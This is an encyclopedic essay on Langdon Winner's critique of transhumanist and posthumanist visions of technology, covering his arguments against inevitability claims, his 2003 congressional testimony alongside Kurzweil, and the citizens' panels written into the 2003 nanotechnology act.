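# Langdon Winner's critique of transhumanism and posthumanist visions of technology

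## Who Langdon Winner is and what he was arguing against

Langdon Winner is an American political theorist who writes about technology. Between 2001 and 2004, in two essays and in testimony to the US Congress, he criticised scientists and writers who hoped that technology would produce beings able to surpass or replace humans. Many of them belong to or are close to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan well beyond present limits. Winner had by then spent some thirty years on the broader question of how far people in an industrial society govern the technical systems they live with, and his critique relies on ideas from that work.

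### Career

Winner comes from San Luis Obispo, California, and took all three of his degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, Bennett (2021) traces much of Winner's outlook to his teachers there, above all Sheldon Wolin, who thought that hierarchies and experts in modern democracies crowd out a livelier kind of self-government. Winner wrote rock criticism for *Rolling Stone* while working on his first book, *Autonomous Technology*. In its preface, Winner (1977) recalled a speech on the Berkeley campus in December 1964 in which the speaker urged students to put their bodies on the gears of a machine that had become odious. He dated his interest in the politics of technology from that moment.

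Winner joined Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, in the mid-1980s and published his second major book, *The Whale and the Reactor*, in 1986. His department works in science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. The university announced his endowed professorship in *Rensselaer Professor Langdon Winner Appointed to the Thomas Phelan Chair* (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, 2005). In 2020, the field's main scholarly society awarded him its career prize. Gallagher (2020), in *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, reported the award and Winner's remark that his lifelong goal had been to foster democratic perspectives in the design and use of technology.

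Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies and advise legislators on them, and a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. In his prize lecture, *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) described himself as a political radical who had welcomed the office but found it too technocratic. He and others had pressed it for years, with little success, to let ordinary citizens take part in its inquiries.

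### Three earlier ideas

*Autonomous Technology* is about the belief that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. Winner calls this belief "patently bizarre" on its surface, but he finds it in novelists, physicists, economists and philosophers over two centuries, and he treats it as a clue. Something autonomous is free of any external law. The external law that ought to govern technology is presumably human will, so if technology really is autonomous, something must have happened to that will.

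His most uncomfortable example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who told the Nuremberg tribunal that nothing could now stop "unleashed technology and science" from destroying mankind. Claiming that nobody controls a technology also lets a person decline responsibility for it. Winner does not accept Speer's claim as an excuse, but he is interested that so many people in Europe and America found it intelligible.

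Critics had already objected to this way of talking. Seymour Melman, who wrote on the military economy, argued that men can be captives only of other men, and that describing people as controlled by their weapons discourages them from acting. Winner accepts much of this criticism. He admits that his approach is one-sided and that the idea of autonomous technology has sometimes been associated with fascist philosophies. He keeps the idea because he thinks the usual ways of discussing politics and technology hide some of the questions it raises.

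One of those questions is what happens to people's aims. Winner introduced the term reverse adaptation for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thinks that people in large technical systems rarely use tools in the way usually assumed, by choosing one to suit an end they already have and judging the result by that end. Most people enter such a system at a single point, as consumers of its output or as working parts of it, and have no say over its goals or design. A general wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, and then a need for everything that keeps cars running. Efficiency and speed, which make sense as standards for a production line, become standards for leisure and learning too.

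School testing is an example. A machine-scored examination can measure only what a student can express by pencilling in squares on a sheet. American high-school students therefore spent much of their time practising for this, and by the 1970s there was concern that their writing was getting worse. An official of the testing organisation reported that, according to teachers, schools would not value writing unless the test required it, so writing could lose importance without anyone deciding that it should. Winner does not call such changes inevitable, since people might with heroic efforts keep technical standards out of the rest of life. But he finds it hard to imagine how they could do so in the long run.

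The third idea is the best known. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), Winner argued that machines and structures can embody particular forms of power and authority. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. His main agricultural example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand-picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from roughly four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. Winner thought the harvester was the natural result of agricultural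 research that had long favoured large producers, not of a deliberate plot.

Winner agrees that it is useful to remind people who look only at hardware that power belongs to people and that the economic system around a machine matters. But if that system were all that mattered, the features of technical things would make no difference, and the harvester's size and price plainly did. The example gives weaker support to a bolder claim he also considers, that some technologies require a particular political order whatever their design, because a smaller and cheaper harvester might have had quite different effects.

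Winner also argued from such cases that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, because equipment, investment and habit later fix the arrangement in place. He therefore compared technical innovations to laws, since both set a framework for later generations, and said that innovations deserve the same scrutiny before anyone adopts them.

### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

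The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species, with man "remaining man". Many later transhumanists have gone further and look forward to the posthuman, a possible future being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Human enhancement, a narrower term, means using genetic, medical or computing technology to improve healthy people and not only to treat illness. Someone can favour enhancement, such as a drug that sharpens memory, without wanting posthumans to exist.

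Critical posthumanism is a current in the humanities that questions the idea of "the human" and its privileged place. Despite its name, it is not a programme for building posthumans. Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that the word can mean either talk about a being that comes after humans ("posthuman-ism") or thought that comes after humanism ("post-humanism"). He and his colleagues intend the second sense. They dispute the doctrine that humans differ in kind from animals and technical objects, but they do not want humans to be superseded.

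The two groups use the idea of the posthuman for different purposes. Transhumanists regard it as a destination, and Herbrechter remarks that they tend to think they know where humanity should go and ask only how to get there. Critical posthumanists mostly use it to show that people have never agreed on what being human means. Herbrechter is hostile to transhumanism, which he associates with the owners of large technology companies, so critical posthumanists may well share an objection aimed at transhumanists. He concedes that academic theorists, who celebrated the cyborg (a being part organism and part machine) in the 1980s and 1990s, often failed to see how their ideas helped a technology-driven capitalism.

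### The setting around 2000

At the turn of the century, several lines of research seemed to bring the posthuman closer. In June 2000, the leaders of the public Human Genome Project and of the company Celera announced a working draft of the human genome. People were already discussing what parents might one day do with such knowledge, including making germ-line changes that a child would pass on to its descendants. Some argued that the eugenics programmes of the early twentieth century were wrong because states coerced people, so the state should not interfere with reproductive choices at all. Muhlnickel (2006), in a review of *Is Human Nature Obsolete?*, reports the historian Diane Paul's reply that state coercion can be wrong without every regulation being wrong or a market in genetic choices being harmless.

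Forecasts about machines were bolder still. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, each published a book of predictions at the end of the decade. Both books alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose article in the magazine *Wired* brought their ideas to a much larger public.

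Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traces his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described humans becoming nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. Moravec was bleaker in *Robot*, where he expected superior robots in a completely free market to drive out humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space. He compared this to the northern mammals that drove almost all the southern marsupials to extinction within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. He thought taxes on the robot industries might support humans for a long while, but that robots would eventually succeed them.

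The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted, which turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski thought people would hand over one decision after another because machines decided better, until society became too complicated for anyone to switch the machines off. He did not expect machines to seize power. His view is very close to the belief Winner had studied in 1977. Joy condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning.

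Joy's own argument rests on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself and spread. The atomic bomb had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy feared that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous research, a step he called relinquishment. Many experts dismissed his scenario as science fiction, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), but the committee credited his article with energising the debate.

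### Winner's texts and the Scranton volume

Winner's part in this debate began with a conference at the University of Scranton, in Pennsylvania, in spring 2001. He published "Are Humans Obsolete?" in the *Hedgehog Review* in fall 2002. On 9 April 2003 he testified at a House Committee on Science hearing on nanotechnology, where Kurzweil was also a witness. NetFuture, a newsletter for which he wrote a column, later printed an abridged version of Winner's statement. His chapter *Resistance Is Futile* (Winner, 2004) appeared last, in the volume that grew out of the Scranton conference. MIT Press issued the book in 2004 with a copyright date of 2005, so references to it differ by a year.

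The editors Baillie and Casey brought together philosophers, theologians, historians and social scientists in *Is human nature obsolete?* (2005). Muhlnickel records that they had asked the speakers whether the genetic engineering of humans calls for a new understanding of what it means to be human, and whether existing knowledge already suggests that there should be, and can be, effective limits on what people do with it.

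The thirteen essays give different answers. Several contributors work in the natural law tradition, which derives moral rules from an account of human nature, so they think a technology that alters human nature threatens the basis of ethics. Harold Baillie argues that altering a body is not the same as altering a self, because people become who they are through their own choices. The philosopher Bernard Rollin also starts from Aristotle but is more permissive, at least about animals. He thinks breeders may change an animal's nature if the change protects its well-being in the conditions it has to live in. For humans, he opposes changes that would cut a person off from others, such as a lifespan of a thousand years. Robert Proctor, a historian of science, finds no evidence in the fossil record for any essence of humanity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a prohibition on one.

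The contributors also differ in tone. Jean Bethke Elshtain, a political theorist, denounces cloning as a "messianic project" to perfect the body, while the theologian Lisa Sowle Cahill worries more about commercial marketing and the unequal distribution of benefits. Mark Sagoff observes that medical ethicists had grown much calmer since the 1970s, as scientists came to see the effects of genes as partial and indirect. Winner's chapter comes last, after LeRoy Walters's essay on genetic intervention. No prominent transhumanist, including Kurzweil and Moravec, contributed a chapter to Baillie and Casey's book, so the advocates Winner criticises there do not get to reply in it.

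## Winner's argument against the advocates of a posthuman future

### Who benefits

Winner (2002) begins *Are Humans Obsolete?* by writing that, from the seventeenth century to the end of the twentieth, mainstream authors had no doubt that science would benefit humanity as a whole, often called "man". New knowledge would bring better health, food, housing, transport and education. Powerful elites would gain too, but these authors assumed that the benefits would eventually reach most of the world's population.

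Winner's early examples are Francis Bacon and René Descartes, philosophers who promoted the new science of the seventeenth century. Descartes thought that keeping his discoveries in physics to himself would have been a sin against the law that obliges people to promote the general good of mankind. He also hoped that such knowledge might make humans "lords and possessors of nature".

People could later judge Descartes' promise by checking whether most of them were healthier and better fed. It is harder to see what the public can expect from people who foresee humanity's replacement. The publisher's summary of Baillie and Casey's volume describes Winner's chapter as a critical look at the "scientific enthusiasts of a posthuman future", and some writers of the period were enthusiastic about far more than better medicine. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with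 a passage in which Moravec describes a "postbiological" world where humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken its place. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, whom The New Atlantis also quotes, expected a "better and more competitive organism" to crowd humans out of their niche on Earth. They denied that humanity would end, since only its biological form would disappear.

The objection depends on that denial. If the new beings count as humanity in another form, the old promise still holds; otherwise, the advocates are asking people to work for somebody else's benefit. The objection also fits some advocates better than others. In his written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Kurzweil appealed to the millions of people with cancer and other diseases who need new treatments, which is much the same promise Descartes made.

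### The inevitability claim

People who expect to gain nothing from a change would normally oppose it, or at least want to discuss it. Winner thinks that promoters of new technology often avoid the discussion by means of the inevitability claim, the statement that a technological change will come whatever people choose. He attacked this claim in MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) and returned to it in the written statement that he gave the House Committee on Science in April 2003. Taken together, the two texts contain an argument that runs as follows:

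1. The promoters of a new technology, who stand to gain most in the short run, speak first and define what the change will involve.
2. They announce that the change is inevitable, so that nobody can guide it or significantly alter it.
3. The people who will have to live with the results hear about it later and raise their doubts more hesitantly.
4. If the change is inevitable, any suggestion from these people is pointless, so they seem to have no legitimate part in the negotiations.
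5. Many of them therefore give up their responsibility as citizens to help decide how schools, clinics, workplaces and homes will use the technology.
6. The promoters meet little opposition, and the forecast comes true.

Winner calls the second step a "clever ploy" and finds it in decades of advertising and public relations. The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms". The fourth step causes most of the political damage. Promoters who call a change inevitable don't have to defend the opinion that it is good, which others may dispute, and anyone who objects looks foolish. Winner calls the last step the law of self-fulfilling prophecy, the only "law" of technological development he takes seriously in the 1998 essay.

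Winner's chapter in the Scranton volume, "Resistance Is Futile: The Posthuman Condition and Its Advocates", summarizes the fourth step in its main title. Television audiences knew the phrase from *Star Trek*, where the Borg, a collective of cyborgs, say it to people they are about to absorb. The Borg suit Winner's argument well because they both predict the outcome and bring it about.

None of the people Winner criticises by name in *MIT Technology Review* was writing about posthumans. The economist Lester Thurow had compared technological change to a "tectonic force" that people must obey and can at best profit from by reading it correctly. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, had drawn up twelve "laws" for the age of digital electronics. Winner accuses both of describing human decisions as if they were facts of nature. He accuses Ann Marsh, who had written in *Forbes* about electronic tracking,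 of fatalism. She feared that the new information systems would make everyone a slave of the state, yet she called for no new law or action by citizens and concluded that the thing was practically here.

The word "ploy" fits Marsh poorly, since she disliked the future she predicted and had nothing to sell. Winner does offer motives for others, saying that prophets of technology earn lecture fees and book contracts, and that their audiences take comfort in believing that somebody has already written the script and that they may find an agreeable part in it.

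Kelly comes closest to the advocates of the posthuman. In *Dos visiones de la civilización tecnológica*, a longer essay from around the turn of the century, Winner quotes Kelly's claim that life has subdued most of the inert matter on Earth and will go on to subdue technology, on an agenda outside human control. Kelly thinks people will have to surrender and will find the result more rewarding than a world of clocks and tools. As Winner reads him, the process will finally combine the artificial with the biological, and any attempt to impose outside standards on it can only do harm.

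Winner answers these arguments with historical research. Historians and sociologists who have studied how technologies develop, he writes, now find ideas of inevitability laughable, because they see engineers, companies and interest groups making choices at every stage. Household refrigerators use electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought decades ago. The historian Thomas Hughes found that electricity networks developed quite differently in England, Germany and the United States.

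These examples are good evidence that people can shape a technology but weaker evidence that they can refuse one, since all three countries built electricity networks and most kitchens acquired a refrigerator. Most of the examples therefore don't count against an advocate who predicts only that posthumans of some sort will exist.

Winner did not think the historians had settled the matter. In the longer essay, he admits that people who work in computing and telecommunications commonly feel carried along by a lawlike process. They point to Moore's law, the observation by a founder of Intel that the computing power available on a chip doubles about every eighteen months, and infer that the rest of society must keep up. He grants that this belief fits their experience. On this account, the inevitability claim is often sincere, which makes it harder to dispel than a sales trick.

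The advocates at the hearing did claim inevitability, but for nanotechnology rather than for posthumans. In the House Committee on Science's record, Kurzweil calls nanotechnology "the inevitable end result" of a long trend towards smaller devices, and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which works to prepare society for nanotechnology, calls its arrival "inexorable". Both also recommended safety rules, so they accepted the claim in Winner's second step that the technology would come but rejected the claim that nobody could guide it.

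In his written statement Winner added a warning that partly conflicts with his first. In 1998 he had feared that people who heard the inevitability claim would give up, but in the cases he now described, people fought back. Talented but inward-looking planners in government, business and the armed forces promoted nuclear power in the United States with talk of electricity "too cheap to meter", and said little about costs, safety or waste. When these problems came to light in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed and companies stopped building plants. European countries were refusing to buy genetically modified food from the United States, and Zambia had turned down modified maize as a gift during a famine.

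The two warnings are compatible if they apply at different times. People whom the planners exclude at the start may stay passive for years and then refuse the finished product. Whether or not they eventually refuse it, they have no influence during the early period, when Winner thinks a technology is easiest to change. Still, the examples show that the fifth step often fails and that confident forecasts are not reliably self-fulfilling.

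### Wealth, power and a divided species

The written statement contains only two sentences about posthumans. In the first, Winner reports that some people have heard of ambitious proposals to use nanotechnology and other "convergent" technologies to create "a race of posthumans" some decades later. (Researchers used "convergent" for fields such as computing and biotechnology that they expected to combine with nanotechnology.) In the second, he says that those not yet persuaded that this is inevitable wonder whether it is a good idea to divide the human species in this way, and whether the public should pay for "such ghoulish research". He names no scientist or institution behind the proposals. He presents the doubts as other people's, although the word "ghoulish" makes his own opinion fairly clear.

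The question about money was somewhat urgent because in May 2003 the House passed a bill authorising $2.36 billion over three years for nanotechnology research and development, as Talbott and Winner (2003) reported in NetFuture. The bill covered the whole field, so the sum does not show how much anyone would spend on altering humans.

Winner does not explain how the species would come to be divided, but the next concern on his list suggests one way. Many people feared that nanotechnology would further concentrate wealth and power and widen the gap between rich and poor. Promoters of earlier technologies had usually predicted that the latest one would spread wealth and opportunity evenly, and they had usually been wrong. Winner remarks that new promoters still promise that everyone will share this time.

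In *Dos visiones*, he gives figures for this from a 1999 United Nations report on human development. The richest fifth of the world's population had about thirty times the income of the poorest fifth in the 1960s and seventy-four times in 1997. The net worth of the two hundred richest people rose from $440 billion to over $1 trillion in the four years to 1998. The richest fifth also accounted for 93 per cent of internet use. The report also objected that biotechnology money went to cosmetic products and slow-ripening tomatoes before drought-resistant crops or a malaria vaccine.

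Winner concedes that the income gap has many political and economic causes, so these figures do not show how much of it is due to technology. The internet figure is also out of date, because access has since spread to most of the world. It is better evidence about who gets a technology first than about who never gets it. Winner's point about research priorities holds up better. He argues that innovation is unrepresentative because most of the world's people have no say in what researchers develop and many get no direct benefit from it. If researchers developed human enhancement in the same way, wealthy buyers would get it first and would also have influenced which traits it improved.

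He connects this with an outlook common in Silicon Valley, which he calls cyberlibertarianism. Its adherents hold that society and government should ask nothing of ingenious innovators, that market forces alone should decide which options succeed, and that those who create the new products deserve the profits. On this view, the best social policy is to get out of the way. Belief in inevitability leads to the same advice, since it also leaves the public with nothing to decide.

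Muhlnickel reports an argument, which he attributes jointly to Cahill, Paul and Winner, against a possible defense of enhancement, that the market leaves the decision with individuals, above all parents. People want children, family life and something to hand on. Companies turn these wishes into projects for controlling children's bodies by falsely claiming that whoever controls the body also controls the person it will become. Parents who buy a genetic improvement may thus believe they are buying a certain kind of son or daughter. Muhlnickel adds that this manipulation is hard to detect in a culture that already admires control of the body, because advertisers are only repeating what their customers believe.

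If this is right, the fact that no official forces parents to choose as they do does not show that the choice is their own. But the argument needs evidence about how parents respond to marketing, and Muhlnickel mentions none. Vaccari (2013) raises a difficulty that remains even if parents see through the advertising. In *La idea más peligrosa del mundo*, a critique of transhumanism that lists Winner's essay among its references, he argues that altering one's descendants, unlike altering one's own body, means acting on other people, who cannot be consulted.

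### Three questions for Congress

Winner told the committee that he did not know enough to judge how likely the various predictions about nanotechnology were, and he doubted that anyone did. His argument therefore does not depend on whether anyone will succeed in making a posthuman. He proposed three questions that Americans should ask before deciding which research deserves public money.

One question was whether to continue the long effort to dominate nature or to look for harmony with it. The advocates of a posthuman future inherit Descartes's wish to be lords and possessors of nature and extend it to the last atom, though they may have changed who benefits. Winner writes sarcastically that God's creation is apparently not all it should be, and that high-tech experts in places like Palo Alto will now remake it according to the values that gave the world Happy Meals and Botox. His serious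 example is the Atlantic cod. Larger boats with better equipment for finding fish brought astonishing catches for a time, and then the cod began to disappear.

Peterson's testimony partly supports Winner's argument. She told the House Committee on Science that the drive to control the physical world is intrinsic to the human species, and that nanotechnology's ultimate goal is "complete control of the physical structure of matter". But she also said that living systems had inspired the technology and that it could make products without chemical pollution. Winner recommends "biomimicry", or design that imitates nature, as an alternative to domination, and Peterson could claim to be practising it. His contrast between domination and harmony is too rough to classify a position like hers.

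Winner also asked whether Americans should promote development in which technical means shape social ends. In what he called the common-sense order, people first work out what they need, debate it, and then choose among the available means. He found the opposite in the reports he had read on nanotechnology and the convergent technologies. Researchers who wanted to do engineering with atoms and molecules were looking for uses that would justify the funding. Some noticed that they might deliver doses of medicine to particular cells. Others considered the size of the defence budget and imagined weapons, and still others thought of the elderly and the disabled. "And, of course, one can always find something," he added. This closely resembles the reverse adaptation he had described in *Autonomous Technology*.

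Thinking of a technology's use late does not make that use less valuable. Medicine that reaches only diseased cells, for example, would help patients even if researchers had considered them last. Winner's complaint is more convincing about public spending, because a government that starts from the available techniques may never ask what its citizens need most.

Vaccari finds a similar gap in the case for posthumans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, values more years of good health, greater intelligence and better control of the emotions because they would make better lives possible. Vaccari objects that having a capacity does not guarantee using it well. Listing the capacities of future beings therefore does not explain which values should guide the change or who should determine them.

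Finally, Winner asked whether it is wise to experiment with applications that are likely to have irreversible effects. His general rule is that a technology is superior if people can reverse the consequences of using it. Some common predictions about nanotechnology involved effects that nobody could ever remove from the environment or from the species exposed to it. Joy's self-replicating machines would be an example. Winner does not apply the rule to posthumans, but they would seem to be another example, since nobody could undo the creation of a new kind of person without harming that person. The rule gives a reason to prefer a reversible technology where there is one, but Congress could not use it to decide how much benefit would justify a permanent change.

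### Experts who rarely object

Winner doubted that professional ethicists would press such questions. He welcomed research on the social effects of nanotechnology, but advised Congress against passing what he called a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He wrote that scholars who study the ethics of a new technology tend to drift towards comfortable or even trivial questions and to avoid anything that might cause conflict. In his view, bioethicists discussed many fascinating things at length but rarely said no, and career-minded social scientists and humanists had become too cosy with scientists and engineers and told them what they wanted to hear.

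Winner's charge resembles what Herbrechter conceded about academic admirers of the cyborg, but it is broader, since Winner blames whole professions for their caution and does not mention critical posthumanism. He offers little support beyond a joke about theorists of intellectual property dancing on the head of a pin. Several of his fellow contributors to the Scranton volume did object, Elshtain emphatically.

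Winner used American medicine as his example of what happens when a narrow group of technical experts sets the direction. He wrote that researchers had spent decades developing ever more exotic treatments that helped drive up costs, while the World Health Organization ranked the United States only 24th for the quality of care its people received. He wanted scholars to present their findings in forums where people from businesses, laboratories, churches and environmental groups could answer them. He also asked Congress to set up citizens' panels, small groups of ordinary people who would hear the evidence and write advice on policy.

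## Winner and Kurzweil before Congress in 2003

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on 9 April 2003 to examine how nanotechnology might affect society. The committee was also considering H.R. 766, a bill that would give the federal nanotechnology programme a basis in law and already provided for research on societal and ethical concerns. The witnesses were Kurzweil, Winner, Peterson and Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment.

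### An intelligence beyond any human's

Winner and Kurzweil first disagreed about safety. When the chairman asked each witness to name the most serious concern, Kurzweil chose self-replication. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves, because defenders had kept them in check by staying a step ahead. Winner objected that viruses stay inside computer systems, but nanotechnology's products would enter human bodies and the biosphere. He wanted small, controlled trials first. Kurzweil replied that nobody was proposing to release self-replicating machines into the natural environment and the industry's ethical guidelines prohibited it. That reply covers only accidents, although Kurzweil had just called deliberate abuse the more serious danger, and a terrorist would ignore the guidelines.

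Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, then raised the prospect of superhuman intelligence. According to the House Committee on Science transcript, he imagined a Neanderthal meeting the first Cro-Magnon and asking, "Is that us?" He wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring, its competitor or a bit of both. He asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30, while Winner said, "Actually, I hope never."

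Kurzweil's answer implies a date of 2029. As of late 2026, that is still more than two years away, but AI systems already outperform specialists at some demanding intellectual work, so the forecast looks much less extravagant than it did in 2003.

Winner answered with a wish rather than an estimate, which fits his written statement that nobody knew enough to judge such predictions. He thought some researchers wanted to replace humanity, and said that science on this scale was "plowing onward to create a successor species to the human being". He predicted that the public would be "profoundly distressed" when it found out, and asked why public money should help produce an eventual race of posthumans.

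Kurzweil rejected the idea of a successor. He said that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, and that engineers had made artificial parts for almost every system of the body. The result would be an enhancement of the human species, which he defined as the species that inherently seeks to extend its own horizons. His examples were all treatments for illness or disability, so they showed that people accept machines in the body but not that they would accept becoming something new. He later conceded that non-biological systems would also come, though he thought humanity's "primary destiny" was to enhance itself.

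Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, worried that talk of a "post-species" would scare people, and asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers had any such goal. She did not answer directly. She sided with Kurzweil on human intelligence, since she expected any new intelligence to become part of who people are. But she thought many proposals for self-replicating machines were untenable, and she wanted research money to go first to the health effects of nanoparticles that consumers were already putting on their skin. Winner had not named any laboratory or programme working on a successor species, and nobody else at the hearing named one. Two of the other three witnesses, though, expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years.

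Near the end, Sherman summed up the disagreement by saying that Kurzweil would count any self-aware, ambitious, exploring entity as human, whereas Winner wanted "to count the fingers and count the toes". Winner replied, without defending a definition, that one important question was "who gets to do the counting at all", because most of the more than six billion people then alive had no part in these projects and might want a say. This reply was stronger than his remark about a successor species, because it holds whether Kurzweil's term or Winner's is right.

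### The citizens' panel and its critics

As a remedy, Winner proposed citizens' panels, whose members would have no stake in the outcome and would be chosen much as courts choose jurors. They would read documents, hear testimony from researchers and arguments from several sides, and deliberate before writing their advice. He suggested they start with whether military uses of nanotechnology would make Americans safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs, neither of which concerns posthumans. Winner saw the panels as a way to open up technology policy in general, and the National Science Foundation was already funding experiments with them.

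Unlike a jury, a panel would only give advice, which avoids a difficulty that Winner himself raised. He complained that schools were falling apart while nanotechnology received hundreds of millions of dollars, and asked who had decided that. "Maybe the answer is the Executive Branch and the Congress," he added. Voters had elected both, and a dozen unelected citizens would have a weaker claim to overrule them. The drawback of an advisory panel is that officials can ignore its advice.

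Winner did not think that professional ethicists could do the job alone. He had complained in writing about their caution, and under questioning he added a reason for it, that they don't want to offend the researchers they work with. Colvin, however, recommended close collaboration. She wanted to attach social scientists to the national nanotechnology centres and have nanotechnologists help review every proposal for research on social effects, because she thought only they could tell which future technologies were realistic. She had a point, since studying a machine that nobody can build wastes money, but her plan would also have given researchers some control over the people studying them.

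Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, distrusted the idea and said the committee seemed ready to put "sociology and literature majors" in charge of defining engineers' goals. He expected panels to add bureaucracy and quagmires, and to give a forum to the "nuts" who had opposed genetically modified food in Europe. He was also suspicious of giving power to people who claim to know the public interest, "because they really think they know, and they might not".

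Winner answered that scientists can supply the knowledge behind a technology and engineers can make it work, but that both can speak only as citizens about what it will mean to the people who live with it. He said quagmires were probably inevitable, so it was better to have an open and critical debate. He did not dispute Rohrabacher's last point. He said distrust of self-appointed guardians was a reason to hear from ordinary people, which was why he had proposed the panels. He did not explain how to keep zealots off them, though choosing members the way courts choose jurors would help, since jurors do not volunteer.

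Kurzweil partly agreed with Winner here. He told Rohrabacher that a panel and a lot of public discussion might be better than the breakdown over modified crops in Europe, and he welcomed open debate but worried about regulation. He hoped debate would let the benefits of the technology arrive smoothly, while Winner wanted it to give the public influence over which research the government funded.

### What Congress enacted

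The committee took up the bill again on 1 May. Its report, the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, proposed an amendment to require citizens' panels on societal and ethical concerns. The committee defeated it by voice vote. It also defeated a proposal by Sherman and Bell to reserve at least five per cent of the money for research on these concerns, but adopted another amendment by Sherman that added the possible development of non-human intelligence to the subjects of that research.

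The bill therefore reached the full House on 7 May without any mention of panels. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2003), the senior Democrat on the committee announced that Johnson would offer a further amendment. The House passed the bill that day by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health summary *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Two days later Winner reported that, "much to everybody's surprise", the bill included his proposal. Johnson's amendment had presumably added it. In Talbott and Winner, the newsletter's editor gave some of the credit to the Loka Institute, which had campaigned for such panels in recent years.

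Winner heard during the summer that the Senate had cut the language on citizens' panels. He recalled in his blog, *Technopolis* (2004), that critics had claimed earlier attempts at citizen participation had failed, which he thought was wrong. The text mentioned the panels again by 18 November, when the Senate passed its version. The House accepted that version two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

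The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) directs the federal programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns. It specifically names the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Sherman's question thus became part of federal law. The programme must consider these concerns partly by holding regular public discussions "through mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". The council of officials overseeing the programme must consider any resulting recommendations.

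This is much weaker than what Winner had asked for. The Act does not specify how many panels to hold, how to choose their members or what they should discuss. It authorises about $3.7 billion over four years but reserves none of it for public participation. Since panels are only one example in a list, officials could hold a few educational events and convene no panels. The wording is still in the U.S. Congress' amended *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023).

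Winner believed that the clause was something of a first in American lawmaking and called it "one small step for American democracy". But he warned in *Technopolis* against a "counterfeit" that would merely consult experts and special interests. The National Institutes of Health already held what it called consensus conferences, but these were very different from the open citizens' meetings of that name in Denmark.

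### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

In March 2008 a group of universities tried the idea on the subject that had divided Winner and Kurzweil. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes six panels, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California, whose 74 members discussed the use of nanotechnology and related fields for human enhancement. The organisers' brochure, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, gives 86 participants, perhaps because some dropped out. The National Science Foundation paid for the research centre that ran the Forum.

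The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens study a technology, question experts and agree on recommendations. Participants received a background document of about sixty pages and met in their own panels for a weekend. Over the following weeks, all six panels joined in nine two-hour online sessions. Some sessions included experts, among them a philosopher and a specialist in regulation. After a second weekend together, each panel wrote a report that all its members could endorse. The organisers paid participants $500 each and gave them a questionnaire before and after the process.

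| Participants' views | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| On a separate question: benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| On the same question: risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| On the same question: no opinion | 55% | 3% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
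| People should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |
| Government should guarantee access if enhancements cost too much | 57% | 63% |
| Average support for government spending on enhancement research (1 to 11) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Participants became more cautious on both questions, although belief in the benefits falls in one of the first two rows and doubles in the other. It probably doubles because more than half of the participants began with no opinion on the second question and almost all of them later formed one. Among those who had an opinion, the share who thought the risks greater rose from about 13 to 29 per cent, while the share who thought the benefits greater fell from about 51 to 47 per cent.

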